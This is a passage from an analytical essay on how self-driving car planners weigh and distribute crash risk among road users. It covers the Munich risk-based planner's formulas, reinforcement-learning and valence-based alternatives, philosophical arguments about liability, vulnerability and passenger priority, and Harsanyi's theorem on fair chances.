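For each path, the planner estimates the risk to every road user. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of positions around it. The planner uses this spread to calculate the probability *p* that the car will collide with that road user at each moment. It multiplies *p* by the estimated harm *H*, which runs from 0 to 1.

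The harm estimate depends on how suddenly a collision would change a person's speed. For road users A and B, with masses *m* and speeds *v*, travelling at an angle α to each other, the change for A is:

Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos α)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist who is moving at 5 metres per second and weighs 100 kg with the bicycle. The square root is the speed at which they meet, 10 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6, because the car is so much heavier. A second formula converts the change into harm:

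*H* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*<sub>area</sub></sup>)

The constants come from US crash records, and *c*<sub>area</sub> depends on where the impact occurs. The researchers fitted separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. *H* is the probability of at least a serious injury, so *p* × *H* is roughly a person's chance of being seriously hurt. The formula doesn't rank death against lifelong disability or include property damage.

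The researchers also deliberately left out age and gender, so the planner equalises risks estimated for a standard person. A frail pedestrian and a healthy one get the same estimate in the same collision, although the frail one is in more danger. The formulas have one entry per road user, so a full bus counts no more than a lone cyclist unless a programmer adds entries for the people on board.

A path's risk to someone is the highest value of *p* × *H*, the probability of a collision times the harm to that person, at any moment along the path. The researchers don't add the values because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. So staying dangerously close to a cyclist for several seconds counts as no riskier than coming equally close for an instant.

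The planner next sorts the paths into four levels of validity. One test is whether a path exceeds the **maximum acceptable risk**. The car may take a path that exceeds it only if no path at a better level is available. In the paper's example, overtaking some cyclists would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them. If the car would otherwise have no valid path, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk.

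A limit of this kind already distributes risk. A maximum of 8 in 100,000 per person rules out manoeuvre A, even though it has the lowest total risk. The researchers do not propose a figure, but they treat the safety of human drivers as a first indication and expect the public to demand considerably more safety from machines. A limit of zero would prevent the car from moving at all, because driving always carries some risk.

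### How the weights decide

Among valid paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk cost is:

*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

Here *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk, which ranks paths the same way as the total when the number of people is fixed. *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference between two people's risks, *J*<sub>M</sub> is the maximin term and *J*<sub>R</sub> is the responsibility term. The equation in the preprint repeats *J*<sub>B</sub> as its last term, but the accompanying text makes clear that this should be *J*<sub>R</sub>.

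The total and equality terms alone show how much the choice of manoeuvre depends on the weights. Let *r* be the weight on equality divided by the weight on the total. Manoeuvre A has an average risk of 10/3 and an average difference of 6, so its score is 10/3 + 6*r*. B's score is 4 + 4*r*/3, and C's is 6 for any *r*. A has the lowest score if *r* is below 1/7, B if *r* is between 1/7 and 1.5, and C if *r* is above 1.5.

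| Manoeuvre | Cost at *r* = 0.1 | Cost at *r* = 1 | Cost at *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3.93** | 9.33 | 15.33 |
| B | 4.13 | **5.33** | 6.67 |
| C | 6 | 6 | **6** |

The same car with the same sensors and estimates could therefore make any of the three manoeuvres. Choosing *r* is the moral decision, and the researchers leave it open. They want road users to agree on the weights, which might differ between countries, cultures or even individuals.

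The formulas do give one reason to keep *r* low. If the safest person in a group of *n* people faces slightly more risk and no one else's risk changes, the average risk rises by 1/*n* of the increase. But the average difference falls by 2/*n* of it, because that person's risk is now closer to everyone else's. The cost changes in proportion to (1 − 2*r*)/*n*, so it falls if *r* is above one-half. At *r* = 1, for example, raising the passenger's risk in A from 0 to 1 would lower the cost from 9.33 to 9, and the car would choose this version over the original.

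This is levelling down again, at a weight far below the one that selects C. It cannot happen, for any number of people, if *r* is one-half or less. The Munich researchers gave all their principles equal weight in simulation, which makes *r* equal to 1. The risk cost they used can favour putting someone at risk for nobody's benefit, though their car may never have done so, because the other terms also affect each choice.

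People whom the choice does not affect can also change what the planner chooses. Its designers average the terms so that their range does not depend on how many road users are present. But suppose the car detects a second pedestrian, whose risk is zero under all three manoeuvres. At *r* = 0.2, the car would have chosen B without her. When she is included, A scores 3.43 and B scores 3.53. The car picks the lower score, so it switches to A, and the first pedestrian's risk rises from 5 to 9. This happens because the equality term compares every pair of people, and B gives three people a risk above the second pedestrian's zero. Someone therefore has to decide how far away a person can be and still count, and a detector that misses people could also change the choice.

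The maximin term differs from the rule of the same name in the three-manoeuvre example. It takes the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on a path, however unlikely, and raises it to a power γ of at least 1. The exponent reduces this figure, which would otherwise be far larger than an ordinary risk because it ignores probability. An exponent of 17 would shrink a harm of 0.5 to less than 0.00001, but a harm of 0.9 only to about 0.17. If a very severe collision is possible, this term could therefore outweigh the others even if all the weights were equal.

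The responsibility term gives a person's risk less weight in the total if that person helped to create the danger. Each road user gets a score of at least 0 and less than 1, which rises if they break a traffic rule. To detect violations, the planner maps the area that each road user could physically and lawfully reach, and a collision outside that area counts against them. A driver also gets a small score for driving a heavy vehicle, regardless of behaviour, or for having more room to avoid the collision, as when a driver runs into the car in front. Whether these factors should reduce the weight of anyone's risk is a separate moral question.

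The researchers say that their design never gives the car a reason to endanger a responsible person for its own sake. That holds if the planner divides the responsibility term by the number of road users, as it divides the total, but the preprint's formula omits this division. The omission may be only a slip, but with three road users it would give anyone with a responsibility score above one-third a negative weight in the total, and making that person less safe would lower this part of the cost.

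Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they argue that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in some situations. The three manoeuvres show such a conflict, since A is best by the total and C by equality. But the Munich researchers hold that no single principle is enough, and the weights are there to handle conflicts between principles. The criticism about context is harder to answer for maximin, because Rawls was concerned with people's prospects over a whole life in a society, whereas the planner's maximin term picks out the worst injury in a conceivable crash.

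### Tests in simulation

The Munich researchers tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios set in cities, on country roads and on motorways. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the hundred highest for each group of road users.

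Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put other people at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. These two groups still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more.

In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attributed this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The benefit to others is therefore clearest in the estimates that the ethical planner was designed to minimise.

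The test was also limited because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The researchers therefore switched off the responsibility term, which remains untested. The test assumed that the car always detected everyone correctly, so the only uncertainty was where they would go. The comparison did not include a planner that minimised only everyone's total risk, so it is impossible to tell whether the equality and maximin terms helped or whether the whole improvement came from considering the risk to other people. When the paper came out, the researchers' university announced that it would try the software on real roads in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

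Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich formulas to train a driving system called EthicAR through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. EthicAR chooses a sideways position, a speed and a planning time, and conventional controllers then steer the car. It earns rewards for making progress, keeping to the desired speed and arriving safely. A separate penalty includes the harm formula and the total, equality and maximin terms, but not the responsibility term.

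The system learns to maximize reward while keeping the risk cost below a set limit. During training, the penalty for risk rises when the system exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. Programmers therefore do not have to set a fixed trade-off between safety and progress, but they still choose the limit and the weights on the three terms. High risks are so rare in ordinary traffic that the system might learn little from them, so Li and Okhrin replay the most informative moments more often. They trained and tested the system on traffic recorded in six US cities, and report that it lowered risk compared with other methods while still driving well.

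Li and Okhrin say that they treat all road users equally. Their ethical cost does, but their reward for driving deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle, and it adds 25 for reaching the destination. The car learns whom to avoid partly from these figures.

EthicAR is a weak test of everyday risk distribution because of how it estimates collisions. It first checks whether the car's planned path overlaps another road user's most likely path, and if it doesn't, the estimated risk is zero. A path that just misses a cyclist therefore gets the same estimate as one that leaves plenty of room, although in ordinary driving a car shifts risk from one person to another largely by changing how much room it leaves each of them. For pedestrians and cyclists, the system also starts from the paths they actually took in the recordings, with some random noise added,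 whereas a car on the road would have to predict those paths.

### Risk from each road user's side

All these calculations rely on the car's own predictions of what might happen. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this misses two differences in risk between the parties. A collision may injure one more than the other, and one may be less able to predict what the other will do. They write that the Munich planner accounts for neither. They are right about prediction, but the harm formula does account for unequal injury, because it gives the cyclist in the earlier example a far larger change in speed than the car.

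Measuring a risk from another person's perspective requires estimating how uncertain that person is about the car's plans, because a surprised driver may react badly. In one merging scenario, the car sped up and took a narrow gap between the first two vehicles when the other drivers could predict it well. When they were less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the second vehicle.

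The researchers tried three levels of uncertainty in each scenario. When the car minimised the average of its own risk and the others' risk, it in effect followed the total rule, counting everyone's risk equally and measuring each from that party's own perspective. This setting reduced the others' risk but modestly raised the car's own.

Its success on total risk is partly built in, since the car was minimising total risk. The failure of the purely altruistic setting is more informative. A car that gives its own passengers no weight will accept a large increase in their risk for a tiny reduction in someone else's. In these simulations, the passengers faced more risk than under the average, but the others were not consistently much safer.

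In the 547 T-junction scenarios, the altruistic car was on average 3.6 to 4.0 metres from the nearest vehicle, compared with 4.1 metres for the selfish car. The altruistic car tended to wait while others went past, and its smaller distance may be partly because the simulated vehicles never slowed down or steered around it, as real drivers often would. The result is still a reason not to equate impartiality with self-sacrifice, since the passengers' risk counts too.

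### Planning by claims

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) start from the claim that a car cannot make moral decisions because it does not understand what its numbers mean. People therefore have to decide in advance how it should respond to everyone around it. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more a collision would injure that person. Programmers then add a weight, or "valence", based on what the public expects, and a "profile", which is a rule for settling conflicts between claims. Under one profile, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put its passenger at severe risk.

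In ordinary driving, the weights multiply the penalty for getting close to someone. If every available action leads to a collision, the car instead calculates each person's expected harm from the probability of each outcome, the change in speed and a constant for vulnerability, and then applies the chosen profile. Evans and colleagues describe profiles based on utilitarianism, on a version of it that accounts for unequal distribution, and on Rawls.

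The Rawlsian profile would ideally give everyone involved the same expected harm, and allows differences only if they benefit those most at risk. Before comparing options, it excludes any that break the traffic code, even in an emergency, or that endanger people who had no part in creating the situation, so the car may never drive onto the pavement. This protects bystanders, but it means a car would have to hit several people in the road even if it could avoid them by crossing an almost empty pavement, at a very small risk to one pedestrian.

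Switching between methods is also a problem because a small change in a car's predictions can trigger it. The car is in ordinary driving as long as it has one path that might just avoid a collision, and in a dilemma if it has none. The Munich planner changes less abruptly because it uses the same risk terms on both sides of its limit and drops only comfort and travel time.

Evans and colleagues intend valences to reflect considerations such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, rather than a group's popularity, and they expect experts to keep revising them as public opinion and the law change. Yet the criteria they mention include age group and gender as well as type of road user. A valence that doubled the penalty for approaching a child would make the car give children more room on every street, and the same line of code could make it give more room to men or to women.

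## Reasons to give some people's risk more weight

A car can give extra weight to some people's risk and still be impartial, but only if people who gain nothing from the extra weight could accept the reason for it. The usual reasons concern who caused the danger, who brought a heavy vehicle onto the road, who benefits from the trip, who is easily hurt, and whom the carmaker has a duty to protect.

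### Causing the danger

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen (2020) imagines three men racing home from a party who jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop in time. She can either hit them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer at Sven, even though that would endanger fewer lives, because the men's recklessness forced the choice.

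Kauppinen then changes the story so that the three men are marathon runners. A misleading sign has sent them off the closed course, and they could not have known that they would meet traffic. They caused the danger, as the racers did, but they are not responsible for it. Each has as strong a claim as the man on the footpath, so the driver should save the three.

On this account, people are responsible for a dangerous situation if they could have known that their action might create it, had a reasonable alternative, and acted voluntarily. This makes them **liable**, which means they lose some of their right not to be harmed, although they may not deserve harm or even blame. Anyone who can redirect the risk should normally move it towards those who are liable, even if more people are hurt. Unlike Sven, the racers took a gamble, and it turned out badly. The racers could easily have avoided the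 danger, so they have a weaker complaint against a rule that makes them bear it.

This rule is impartial, since Sven would lose the same protection if he had been racing, but a car could hardly apply it. Kauppinen concedes that present and near-future cars cannot detect the cues that distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake. A planner with a responsibility term based on traffic violations would treat the lost runners like the racers. Sensors also cannot determine whether a man is walking in the road out of carelessness or because the street has no pavement.

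Kauppinen suggests that human drivers could take over where there are many pedestrians, but admits that this would probably mean more accidents. That is a lot of harm to accept for a judgment that few drivers would have time to make. A ban on steering at uninvolved people, which some legal rules contain, would protect Sven without requiring any judgment about the racers, but it would also sacrifice the three lost runners.

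In *Autonomous car poll* (2014), a survey of readers of the robotics website Robohub, 70 per cent rejected a car that would always hit people who break traffic laws rather than people who obey them, and 20 per cent accepted it. But the question covered any violation, including those that had nothing to do with the crash, so the result is little evidence for or against Kauppinen's narrower principle.

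### Bringing a car onto the road

In another of Kauppinen's cases, Jerry maintains his self-driving car well, but a freak fault sends it towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry did nothing wrong, but he knowingly chose an activity that could endanger others, and Janey did not. Kauppinen concludes that Jerry is slightly liable and should bear more of the risk. As the car cannot split the harm between them, it could choose at random, with perhaps a four-fifths chance of endangering Jerry rather than Janey.

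Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that people who choose to ride in vehicles should bear more risk than pedestrians and cyclists, because walking endangers nobody and cycling endangers others only a little. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several passengers.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) object that a person whose autonomous car crashes did the same as other users and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability, because the question is who should fairly bear a harm that someone must bear. Lawlor assumes that passengers have no responsibility for how a fully automated car behaves. Kauppinen could agree, since Jerry's liability comes from having the car on the road, not from how it steers.

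The argument is weaker for other passengers. A child in the back seat did not choose to ride, and someone on the way to hospital may have had no alternative. Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, proposes that an activity imposes risk in the relevant sense if people may do it only while observing certain duties of care. Jerry, who must maintain his car, meets this test, while Janey, who has no duty to take care when she sunbathes, does not. A person who hails a driverless taxi has hardly any such duties, because the company maintains the car and the software drives it.

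The principle is also harder to accept when the car carries several people. Kauppinen suggests odds only for a single user. If the same odds applied to a car carrying four people, and everyone hit or driven into the ravine died, the expected deaths would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.4, compared with 1 if the car always hit Janey. Four people probably don't give up that much protection by taking a taxi.

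The argument could also count against people who still drive themselves. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue that under some plausible conditions, driving a standard car instead of riding in an autonomous one would become like driving drunk. Passengers in autonomous cars might then claim priority over human drivers. Berkey would accept this if everyone had roughly equal access to the safer cars. But while those cars remain expensive, most people who drive themselves will not have meaningfully chosen the greater danger.

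### Benefiting from the trip

Standard risk management counts every life equally, regardless of who benefits from the risk. Goodall considers this a shortcoming, since the people exposed to a risk do not all benefit from it equally. Perhaps passengers should accept more of the danger because they benefit from the trip.

However, pedestrians also benefit from traffic, since their food comes by road and they may be passengers on another day. A book review in Jotwell, an online law journal, suggests that it may be too strict to condemn people for imposing risks that are reciprocal and have widely shared benefits. But the risks between cars and pedestrians are far from reciprocal, and some people rarely ride in a car.

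A more serious difficulty is that the person who benefits may not be at the scene. If an empty delivery van must endanger one of two pedestrians, it cannot transfer any risk to the customer at home, though the customer could still help to pay compensation. When the beneficiary is in the car, the benefit usually comes from the same choice that put the car on the road, so considering both would count that choice against the passenger twice. A child on the way to the dentist benefits without having chosen the trip, and her benefit seems a poor reason to expose her to more danger.

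### Physical vulnerability

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) includes protecting vulnerable users "foremost" among the widely accepted principles that crash software should follow. Monash University argues that protecting them may require discriminating by level of vulnerability and accepting more risk for passengers, in *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, a submission to Australia's National Transport Commission.

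Much of the protection of vulnerable road users requires no special weight. A pedestrian is more likely than a passenger to die in a collision, so minimising expected deaths already favours giving her more room. Giving her risk extra weight because she is vulnerable would count her vulnerability twice.

Two of the three manoeuvres described earlier show how much extra weight it would take to change a decision. A has risks of 0, 1 and 9 for the passenger, cyclist and pedestrian, while B has risks of 3, 4 and 5. These are chances of death, so they already reflect how easily each person is hurt. With equal weights, A is better because its total risk is 10 and B's is 12. If the cyclist's and pedestrian's risks get the same extra weight, B is better only when each counts more than three times as much as the passenger's. If only the pedestrian's risk gets extra weight, B is better once that risk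 counts more than 1.5 times as much as each of the others.

Someone who favours the threefold weight has to explain why preventing one pedestrian's death is worth more than preventing three passengers' deaths. The pedestrian's vulnerability cannot be the reason, since the probabilities already include it. A better reason would be that the pedestrian didn't bring the car onto the road, but this repeats the argument about Jerry.

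Some systems use a strict ranking instead of weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* describes an earlier planner that reduces collision risk for one road user after another, in order of priority. Applied literally, a ranking that put pedestrians above passengers would allow a large risk to a passenger in order to remove a tiny one from a pedestrian. Weights avoid this, but small changes in them can suddenly change the car's choice. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scored four paths by how well each matched the reasons of a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. With equal weights, overtaking through a small gap scored highest and staying behind lowest, but small changes in the weights could change which path scored highest.

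### Protecting the passenger

A passenger may expect her car to give her safety extra weight because it acts for her in traffic. People accept some partiality of this kind. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, describe a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless you divert it towards your own four children. Most people agree that you may choose not to divert it. A manufacturer might claim a similar but weaker duty to its customers.

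But the parent in this example refuses to kill, whereas a car that swerves into a bystander to save its passenger kills someone. An agent also cannot do for a client what the client has no right to do. Kauppinen thinks a driver whose car is already out of control might be allowed not to steer to her own death, but she may not steer into a bystander to save herself. A programmer has even less excuse, with no life at stake and no special duty to either party. Asking buyers to accept a tiny chance of dying in a rare crash also demands less than asking someone to accept almost certain death.

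Lin (2016) points out in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that a car designed only to protect its occupants should hit the lightest object available. It would hit a child rather than an adult, and a motorcycle rather than a truck.

A rule that protects passengers would protect anyone who became one, but some people are more likely to be passengers than others. Berkey expects the first autonomous cars to belong mainly to wealthier people, so giving passengers priority would move risk from the rich to the poor. In one of Berkey's examples, a small car has stopped across the road in front of an autonomous SUV. If the SUV swerves into a wall, its occupant has about a 2 per cent chance of dying. If it crosses to the far shoulder, its occupant will suffer at most a minor injury, but there is a 70 per cent chance that an oncoming truck will hit the stopped car, and both people in that car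 would then have about a 90 per cent chance of dying.

Protecting the SUV's occupant therefore raises expected deaths from 0.02 to 1.26. The SUV may also hit nothing itself, in which case the crash would not appear on its record.

Berkey argues that makers of autonomous cars should distribute road risks as equally as possible unless there is a compelling reason not to, such as reducing total harm. This rules out systematically favouring the cars' occupants over people in human-driven vehicles. One objection is that manufacturers already sell large SUVs that protect their occupants at other people's expense. Berkey finds this troubling too, and suggests that people overlook it because making most products safer for their users doesn't endanger anyone else.

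Another objection is that even autonomous cars that favor their own passengers could make everyone safer than they are today. Berkey agrees that such cars would be better than no autonomous cars, but doubts that these are the only options. Buyers may want cars that favor them, but Berkey thinks they should accept impartial ones once they learn how much safer these are than driving, though he offers no evidence that they will.

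Berkey also limits the duty. Every firm must avoid being the first to sell cars that favour their occupants, but once one firm does so, the others are probably permitted to follow, because holding back would no longer change who bears the risk. This makes the duty easy to undermine, especially since a violation could be hard to detect. Goodall warned that a maker could hide self-protection inside a neural network and that only long-term crash trends would reveal it. Berkey would prefer a legal requirement.

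### Claims and valences

Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory can combine several of these reasons in one program, because it accounts for both how badly a collision would hurt people (their claims) and whom the public expects the car to protect (their valences). *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary crash to show how the car's actions depend on its profile, the rule for settling conflicts.

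The car measures a person's claim by multiplying their change in speed in a collision by a vulnerability constant, 1/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a serious injury. The constant is 1 if serious injury is impossible and 2 if its probability is one-half. Because a manoeuvre can go wrong, the car averages the harm over the possible outcomes. In Evans and colleagues' example, a car that aims for a middle path stays on it 80 per cent of the time and ends up on each neighbouring path 10 per cent of the time.

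The example ranks people's valences by age and type of road user, from highest to lowest: young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. An elderly passenger therefore outranks a 40-year-old pedestrian. Between groups, the one with more high-ranking members takes priority.

A self-driving car carrying one young person and two adults can hit a young pedestrian, another car or a wall. A car that follows "risk-averse altruism" protects the highest-ranked person unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk. A car that follows "threshold egoism" protects its passengers unless this puts someone of higher rank at severe risk.

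| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 metres per second | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 metres per second | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, sparing the pedestrian would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic car switches to protecting them. Aiming for the pedestrian gives the passengers an expected harm of 2.46, from a one-in-ten chance each of hitting the other car (a harm of 8.77) or the wall (15.80) by mistake. Aiming for the wall would give them 12.64. The egoistic car also switches, because hitting the pedestrian would put someone of higher rank at severe risk. At the lower speed, neither collision counts as severe, so each car keeps its original priority.

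The names of the profiles are misleading because the altruistic car runs over the pedestrian at the speed where she most needs its help. A slight difference in speed can also reverse the decision. Evans and colleagues note that designers could choose many compromises that reduce harm to both sides.

The claims also do less to protect vulnerable people than the theory suggests. At the higher speed, the pedestrian's harm from a direct hit is 15.7, slightly less than the passengers' 15.8 from hitting the wall. The vulnerability constant is about 1.11 in both cases, even though the passengers are inside a car. In this example, the pedestrian's priority comes almost entirely from her rank.

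Evans and colleagues admit that their theory discriminates between road users, and they worry that public opinion could produce rankings that threaten people's rights. They mention that ethical rules might restrict the ranking to types of road user. Public expectations alone cannot make a valence impartial, because people at the bottom of the ranking can ask why their protection should depend on what others expect.

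### Helmets and seat belts

Some rules penalise people without using any personal trait. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet, and the rider without a helmet has a 50 per cent chance of dying if hit. An essay in Zócalo Public Square cites a US government report that helmets reduce fatalities by 22 to 42 per cent. At the upper figure, the helmeted rider's chance of dying is 29 per cent, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would have the car hit that rider.

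| Rule | Helmeted rider's risk | Other rider's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | 29% | 0% | 0.29 |
| Ignore helmets and choose at random | 14.5% | 25% | 0.395 |
| Hit the rider without a helmet | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

If only one of two riders wears a helmet, a car that minimises expected deaths always hits that rider. Lin and others worry that this would discourage people from wearing helmets. In this situation, a rider is always safer without one. Taking off your helmet cuts your risk of death from 14.5 per cent to zero if the other rider wears one, and from 29 to 25 per cent if they don't, because the car is then equally likely to hit either of you. But if both riders take off their helmets, each one's risk rises from 14.5 to 25 per cent.

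In practice, the incentive would be tiny. A helmet lowers the risk of death by 21 percentage points in an ordinary crash and raises it by at most 14.5 points in this dilemma. Even if all other riders wore helmets, riding without one would be safer only for someone who expected to face such dilemmas about one and a half times as often as ordinary crashes.

The unfairness remains even if nobody changes their behaviour. As Goodall objects, the car targets people who paid for safety and spares those who did not. This doesn't violate impartiality in Gert's sense, because the car would hit the other rider if the two swapped helmets. It is still unfair because one rider made a collision more dangerous for himself by going without a helmet, and the rule therefore directs the collision at the rider who took precautions.

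It doesn't follow that the car should hit the rider without a helmet. On Kauppinen's account, people become liable by creating a dangerous situation, and riding without a helmet didn't create this one. Evans and colleagues add that a car that chose to hit that rider could appear to punish people for breaking the law.

If the system ignores helmets, both riders have the same chance of being hit, so wearing a helmet always makes a rider safer. Ignoring helmets also adds about 0.1 expected deaths each time the dilemma occurs. In the Robohub poll, 2 per cent of readers chose to hit the helmeted rider and 10 per cent chose to hit the rider without a helmet. 45 per cent wanted the car just to brake, 3 per cent wanted a random choice, and 30 per cent thought the car shouldn't be able to detect helmets. Lin warned in the same article that a company could be legally liable for having such information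 and not using it, so it may be safer not to collect it.

Furey and Hill make a similar argument about seat belts. A car that cannot stop will hit a vehicle whose passenger is not wearing a seat belt, unless it diverts into one whose passenger is. To maximise the number of lives saved, the car would have to divert. Furey and Hill think this seems immoral, and conclude that discouraging recklessness matters. But unlike in the helmet case, the car must change course to hit the more careful person. Suppose instead that it is heading for the belted passenger and could divert into the unbelted one. If discouraging recklessness were a strong reason, the car should divert, but that seems wrong too. The reaction to the original case may therefore owe more to a reluctance to redirect danger than to a concern with discouraging recklessness.

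The same problem arises with other facts about risk. US crash figures that Goodall cites suggest that when a drunk driver collides with a similar sober driver, the drunk driver is twice as likely to die. A car that used this information to minimise deaths would steer towards the sober driver.

A system cannot ignore everything that protects people, however, because a car's body is also protective equipment, and ignoring it would mean treating a driver and a cyclist as equally exposed. A helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone else, whereas a heavy vehicle protects its occupants partly by making collisions worse for others. This gives programmers a reason to ignore helmets and seat belts while counting a vehicle's weight. It may also help explain why 20 per cent of Robohub's readers would have a car hit an SUV instead of a compact car, ten times as many as would have it hit the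 helmeted rider. Robohub's own explanation is that driving either vehicle is legal, while riding without a helmet often is not.

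## Fair chances and fair outcomes

Suppose none of these reasons for favouring anyone applies. A car's brakes have failed on a narrow road, with Ann standing on the left and Bob on the right. They are the same age, neither did anything wrong, and anyone the car hits will die. The car can steer at Ann, choose between them at random and steer at that person, or try to skid between them, which has an even chance of missing both and otherwise kills both. The table treats the random choice and the skid as coin tosses.

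| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed victim | Ann dies | Ann dies | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Coin toss | Ann dies | Bob dies | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Shared fate | Both die | Nobody dies | 50% | 50% | 1 |

A system that minimises expected deaths ranks these options equally. Many people would say steering at Ann is worse than tossing a coin, because it gives her no chance. The dispute over whether they are right goes back to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

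### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three assumptions. The first is that each person's ranking of prospects fits expected utility theory, which means that we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that a better prospect always has a higher probability-weighted average utility. The second is that the moral ranking of prospects fits the theory too. The third is that the moral ranking obeys **ex ante Pareto**: a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Harsanyi proved that the moral ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's utilities.

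*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves this for two people sharing out fruit, and the same steps work for injuries. Each person has a utility of 1 for being unhurt and 0 for dying. If Ann would be indifferent between suffering her injury for sure and a gamble that leaves her unhurt with probability *a* and otherwise kills her, the injury has utility *a* for her. Bob's injury has utility *b*, defined in the same way. On the moral scale, both being unhurt has value 1 and both being dead has value 0. The task is to find *x*, the moral value of both being injured.

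In a joint coin toss, heads injures both Ann and Bob, and tails kills both. In a split toss, heads injures Ann and kills Bob, while tails kills Ann and injures Bob. Either toss gives each person an even chance of injury and an even chance of death, so by ex ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good.

The joint toss is worth *x*/2. To value the split toss, let *w*<sub>A</sub> be the moral value of Ann being unhurt and Bob dead. If Bob is dead either way, only Ann's prospects can matter, so Ann being injured and Bob dead is worth *a* × *w*<sub>A</sub>. By the same reasoning, Bob being injured and Ann dead is worth *b* × *w*<sub>B</sub>. The split toss is worth the average of these two values, so:

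*x* = *w*<sub>A</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>B</sub>*b*

Ex ante Pareto depends only on each person's own prospects, not on whether their fates are linked. For the same reason, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that a coin toss to decide which of two people is harmed is as good as one to decide whether both or neither are harmed.

The theorem doesn't require us to count people equally. If Ann and Bob are both unhurt, *a*, *b* and *x* are all 1, so the weights add up to 1, but they could still be 0.9 and 0.1. A car with those weights would treat Ann's death as nine times as bad as Bob's and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

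Equal weights require a further axiom of impartiality. Here, anonymity about outcomes is enough, which means that Ann living while Bob dies is exactly as good as Bob living while Ann dies. Both weights are then one-half, and all three prospects in the table are equally good.

That axiom is plausible here because Ann and Bob have the same amount to lose. When people differ, someone has to choose a common scale to compare them. For the eight-year-old girl and the 80-year-old woman discussed earlier, a scale from 0 to 1 for each person makes their deaths equally bad, while a scale of remaining years makes the girl's death much worse. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with both scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so one can turn a weighted sum into a plain sum by building the weights into the scales. Asking people about risk doesn't help choose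 a scale, because how Ann compares her own injury with her own death doesn't show how her death compares with Bob's.

### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967) argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that a moral ranking should not have to fit expected utility theory, because it matters whether people get a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) illustrate this in *Fairness and risk attitudes* with two patients who have equal claims to a single kidney. It would be equally good for either patient to get it, but holding a lottery seems better than simply giving it to one of them. Expected utility theory cannot allow this if it describes outcomes only by who gets the kidney, because it gives a gamble between two equally good outcomes the same value as each outcome.

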